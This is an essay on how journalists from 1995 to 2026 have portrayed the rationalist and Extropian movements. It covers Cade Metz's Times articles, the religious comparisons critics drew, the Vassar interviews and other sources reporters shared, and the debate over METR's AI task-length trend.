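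Aaronson summed up the thesis of Metz's article as the claim that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. Frank had also mentioned the far right in Harper's, but only in a long comic sentence about forty people in a survey. He was more worried that the rationalists had given up on politics altogether. Metz may have turned Frank's minor joke into his main charge, or at least the two writers noticed the same people and judged their importance very differently.

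Showing that the blog was a gateway requires evidence that people's views changed after they started reading it. Kelsey Piper, a journalist close to the rationalists, says she suggested that Metz check the blog's annual reader survey, compare it with surveys of other people, and look at traffic to right-wing websites. A survey would have shown how many readers held extreme views, but not whether they got them from the blog. Aaronson thought the blog also influenced readers in the other direction. He credited Alexander with talking some of them out of voting for Trump, because Alexander was willing to take right-wing arguments seriously.

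Alexander objected most to a passage about Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*. The article said that Alexander had "aligned himself" with Murray in one post, and it also described Murray's views on race and intelligence. Alexander replied that the post was about poverty. He had agreed with Murray that a 55-year-old truck driver in Kentucky was unlikely to learn to code, and that a guaranteed income would help such people more.

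Metz defended the passage three years later in an interview with the blogger Zack M. Davis, who signs himself ZMD and has also often criticised the rationalists. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*, ZMD (2024) called the passage guilt by association. Metz answered that it was true, that Alexander and his readers often discussed these subjects, and that the story rested on a great deal of reporting, not all of which appeared in print. Some commenters on the interview thought Metz had understood Alexander's opinions correctly but cited the wrong post. Others replied that a newspaper making such a serious suggestion has to print its evidence. They are right about that, whatever Metz had in his notes, because readers could judge only what the Times printed.

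Thiel's role in the coverage also changed. In the early features he appeared as a donor whose gifts anyone could check against the institute's tax filings. Alexander said the 2021 article linked him to Thiel and other right-wing figures by "six degrees of Kevin Bacon". He had met Thiel once, at a party, and they had exchanged about two sentences. A donor who provides a quarter of an organisation's income may well influence it, but a link through a few acquaintances shows little, because a large part of San Francisco's population is linked to Thiel that way.

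Noahpinion's *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists* disputed the larger claim that Slate Star Codex had influenced the technology industry's politics. Technology companies had supported the Black Lives Matter protests and banned Trump from their sites after the attack on the Capitol, so a decade of the blog seemed to have had no such effect. This was a good argument in 2021, but it is weaker now that several of the industry's richest men have become close to Trump. Their shift is not evidence that the blog caused it, however.

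Much of the argument over the Times article made no progress because people were answering different questions. *The Framers and the Framed*, from The Scholar's Stage, identified about half a dozen, including whether the Times should have printed the surname and whether the article misrepresented the blog. Someone could think the Times had the right to print the name and still find the article unfair.

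### Religion as something to attend

The essayists of 2008 to 2014 found their parallels with religion mostly in books. Later reporters could draw the comparison without having read Frank or Horgan, by attending the Secular Solstice, a winter ceremony with songs, speeches and candles that rationalists hold in several cities. Tara Isabella Burton, who writes about religion, went to one in New York for a 2018 Religion News Service article. In an extract that appears in Mosaic's *Silicon Valley's Pseudo-Religious Awakening* (2023), she describes it as a version of Hanukkah without God, with battery-operated candles.

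Metz's 2025 article covered the Solstice and Lighthaven, the former inn where Frank had taken his workshop. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, ZMD (2025) questioned him about the article eight days after it came out. ZMD asked why Metz had written of the rationalists' "near-religious concerns" about AI rather than just "concerns". Metz said he was explaining an unfamiliar group to ordinary readers, and that people who had belonged to it for years used the same language or stronger.

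They disagreed more sharply about the article's audio commentary, where Metz had said there was no hard evidence that AI would soon match the human brain, and had called the belief "an argument based on faith". ZMD replied that an uncertain argument from probabilities is different from a leap of faith, and gave an example. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long the same tasks take a person. It had found that this length was doubling about every seven months. If *L*₀ is the length today, the length after *t* months is

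*L*(*t*) = *L*₀ × 2^(*t*/7).

Metz replied that METR had also found that AI tools slowed some programmers down, that trend lines sometimes stop, and that these trends were "logarithmic", not exponential. The first two points were reasonable. ZMD didn't challenge the third, but it was wrong, because anything that doubles at regular intervals is growing exponentially. Such growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which may be what Metz was remembering.

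At the rate METR measured, the tasks AI systems can complete would have become almost five times as long in the sixteen months after the interview. AI systems now often finish day-long programming jobs, so the growth did not stop. Metz was right that nobody could say exactly how engineers would get there. But ZMD had pointed to a measurement that could have come out differently, so people who rely on it are not relying on faith. The trend does not settle whether a highly capable AI would be dangerous. That question depends on arguments like Omohundro's about what goals such a system would have.

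ZMD also brought up Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI and has put the danger at more than 50 percent. Hinton clearly did not get the idea from a Harry Potter story. Metz, who had broken the news of Hinton's departure, replied that many of Hinton's own students disagreed with him. Their disagreement is a good reason to report both sides, but it doesn't justify calling only one of them religious.

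One commenter said that rationalists hear "near-religious" as an insult because many of them think badly of religion, but that many Times readers are religious and might take it to mean that the concern is about the end of the world, makes moral demands, or holds a community together. The commenter concluded that a religious metaphor would suit a reporter who wanted to needle rationalists while seeming even-handed to everyone else. Another commenter found the article loaded with religious phrases and objected that Metz had asked an archaeologist and a nun who teaches theology about Lighthaven. Metz may not have meant to needle anyone, since consulting a theologian tends to produce a religious interpretation.

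Readers outside the group thought Metz had been too kind. SFist's *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025) complained that he never mentioned the Zizians, a small group of vegan anarchist transhumanists that had split off from the rationalists. The Browser's *Rationalist Life* (2025), a summary of an insider's article in Asterisk, says people have linked the Zizians to six violent deaths. SFist also wondered whether somebody in the movement had asked a friend at the Times for a favour, but offered no evidence. Metz's article was full of religious language but left out the offshoot that best fitted the word "cult", and the critics who noticed this were not the ones who objected to the religious language.

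By 2026 the comparison to religion had spread to the rationalists' opponents. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports philosopher Émile P. Torres's view that people who fear AI and people who want to build it faster share a futuristic faith. The article begins with a man who had thrown a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home the month before. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested a suspect outside OpenAI's offices. The early features describe no such violence, and their writers mostly found their subjects harmless.

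### The Extropians in 1994 and 1995

Reporters were writing articles like these before the Singularity Institute existed. In October 1994 Wired published Ed Regis's "Meet the Extropians", about a group of Californian transhumanists who had named themselves after the opposite of entropy. A New Republic review of Mark O'Connell's book *To Be a Machine* recalled the article. The Extropians expected to store their minds in computers and freeze their bodies. They had their own handshake and called a gathering an "Extropaganza". One founder, Max O'Connor, had renamed himself Max More. *The Politics of Transhumanism* quotes him telling Regis that his goal was "always to improve, never to be static".

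Regis's article was enthusiastic, so it lacks the sceptical narrator. A British reporter supplied one five months later. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, spent a wet Sunday with the Extropians of Los Angeles for a cover story in The Observer, the London Sunday newspaper. His article matches the template surprisingly well:

| Part of the template | The Observer, March 1995 |
|---|---|
| Sceptical outsider | McClellan has doubts but doesn't want to "rain on their parade" |
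| Workshop or party | A meeting in a crowded apartment, ending in an elaborate handshake |
| Harry Potter novel | More's childhood comic books and his large science-fiction collection |
| Relationships and cryonics | Romana Machado, who is bisexual and "non-monogamous"; More's contract to have himself frozen |
| Thiel's money | No rich backer; the group's institute is "just scraping by" |
| Religious comparison | A headline about a "Californian cult"; More's hope that people will be "as gods" |

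The article lacks only what did not exist yet, such as Yudkowsky's novel and PayPal, which Thiel later co-founded. McClellan also noticed, as Frank did with Vassar, that the most peculiar ideas became persuasive when explained calmly. He listened to More argue that being frozen was less ghastly than burial, and found himself "being drawn in". He described the Extropians as libertarians, two decades before the subtitle in Harper's, and reported More's proposal to privatise the oceans and the air.

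The mood was quite different, because the Extropians were almost entirely cheerful. One of them told McClellan that they planned to explore the universe and then meet at its far edge to swap stories and show slides. The article doesn't mention machines killing everyone, though the Extropians discussed such dangers among themselves long before public coverage did. *A Double Feature on the Extropians*, whose writer read through their old online forum, expresses surprise at how much of today's debate about AI and existential risk was already there in 1996.

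### Looking for signs of influence

In 1995 at least one newspaper certainly reused another's article. On 1 April, six days after The Observer's cover story, the Ottawa Citizen (1995) described the same T-shirts, greetings and invented words in nearly the same sentences. It also had the same joke, that the name of an Extropian called Simon! D Levy needed more "boundless optimism". Two reporters would not write that independently, so the Canadian paper had presumably bought the piece.

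Nobody seems to have found anything like this connecting the four later articles to those of 2007 to 2016. A citation, a link, or a reporter's statement about which articles had shaped the work would also be good evidence. Metz had two chances to make such a statement in his interviews with ZMD, but he explained his choices by what rationalists had told him and what his readers needed. In March 2024 he said he had not read Marantz's article, but it was only five days old, so we can infer little from this about what else he had read.

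A repeated mistake would be better evidence of borrowing than a repeated accurate detail, which any careful reporter would find. Thiel did fund the institute and many rationalists are polyamorous, so later writers who mention these facts need not have taken them from an earlier feature. But if Maisonneuve's error about who co-founded the Singularity Institute appeared in an article from the 2020s, the writer probably got it from Maisonneuve or from somebody who had read it.

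There is much better evidence that the reporters shared sources. Michael Vassar talked to Farman in 2009 and to Frank in 2013. Metz also interviewed him, and they discussed Alexander's posts on the far right. A commenter on ZMD's first interview read the transcript and was struck by how little Metz followed up. Vassar mentioned Kurzweil, Singularity University and Leverage, while Metz kept asking who had met Thiel, and how. In August 2025 Vassar was still part of an email exchange with Metz, which somebody later posted as *Conversation Among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*. A shared source can make two articles resemble each other, but Frank and Metz wanted different things from Vassar. Frank let him talk about the collapse of civilisation and made him a character in the article, while Metz wanted connections between powerful people.

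The movements shared members too, so reporters working twenty years apart met some of the same people. In a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, More recalls that Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom took part in the Extropians' discussions. He adds that the novelist Charles Stross, who later co-wrote *The Rapture of the Nerds*, credited years of reading their mailing list for the ideas in another of his books. Robin Hanson, whom McClellan called the chief thinker in the Extropians' magazine, was already proposing a market in ideas. He later developed this into futarchy, a system of government by betting market that some of Less Wrong's readers favoured. Yudkowsky wrote much of the Sequences on a blog he shared with Hanson.

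This explanation also accounts for the changes in later articles, which mostly followed the facts. Workshop scenes disappeared when the workshops stopped, and ceremonies and an event centre appeared once the rationalists had them. Thiel became less important as a donor when other people gave more. If later writers had been copying the articles of 2012 to 2016, one would expect the old scenes to keep appearing after the things they described were gone.

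Other choices are harder to explain in this way. A reporter writing about Lighthaven doesn't have to ask a nun about it, and Kriss could have defined rationalism without mentioning polycules. These choices probably come from the habits of magazine writing. Articles on almost any subculture work well with a narrator who visits as an outsider, hesitates and is half persuaded, and McClellan was using one in 1995. Early features may also have encouraged later writers to look for particular details, especially at Harper's, where an editor commissioning Kriss could easily have remembered Frank's article. But that is a guess, and there is far better evidence that the similarities come from shared people and an older form.

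### The articles their subjects preferred

Rationalists did not reject every article that used the familiar parts. ZMD told Metz that two New Yorker articles, Marantz's and a 2020 piece by Gideon Lewis-Kraus about the fight over Slate Star Codex, were much fairer than his. Metz replied that he didn't think The New Yorker had been fair to *his* point of view. Aaronson also preferred the 2020 piece, partly because it quoted Alexander for a few uninterrupted sentences. He thought the Times had cut Alexander's quotations so short that readers could not tell why anyone liked him. Frank had quoted his subjects at length, which served them better.

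Aaronson liked Tom Chivers's book about the rationalists best of all. A commenter on his post credited the access Chivers got through Paul Crowley, a longtime member who had introduced him to people. The commenter advised rationalists to give long interviews only to journalists whom a trusted friend could vouch for, and otherwise to treat an interview like a conversation with the police. Following this advice would probably produce kinder articles, but it would also keep out people like Frank, whom nobody had vouched for when Vassar spoke to him in a lobby.

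Some readers who care about AI safety found Marantz's article balanced, funny and surprisingly good. The Center for AI Safety, a research group, lists it on its website. Crowley, who appears in the article, was less satisfied because it focused on the people rather than their ideas. His complaint would apply to nearly every feature about the rationalists, since features are built from people and scenes.

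Even the 2021 Times article won Alexander some readers. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, the blog he started after the dispute, several people wrote that they had never heard of him before the article. One concluded from it that he was open to any viewpoint as a starting point for discussion, and subscribed. Another commenter doubted that this was typical and imagined someone at a family dinner vaguely recalling that Alexander was "problematic". People put off by the article were unlikely to go to his blog to say so, so the comments aren't good evidence of which reaction was more common.

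The journalist who writes the newsletter Newcomer defended the Times and asked Alexander for comment. In Newcomer's *Weekend reading*, Alexander replies that he wants no more pieces about himself and would prefer not to contribute to them. A few years later, Alexander had dinner with Kriss, who had come to San Francisco for Harper's.
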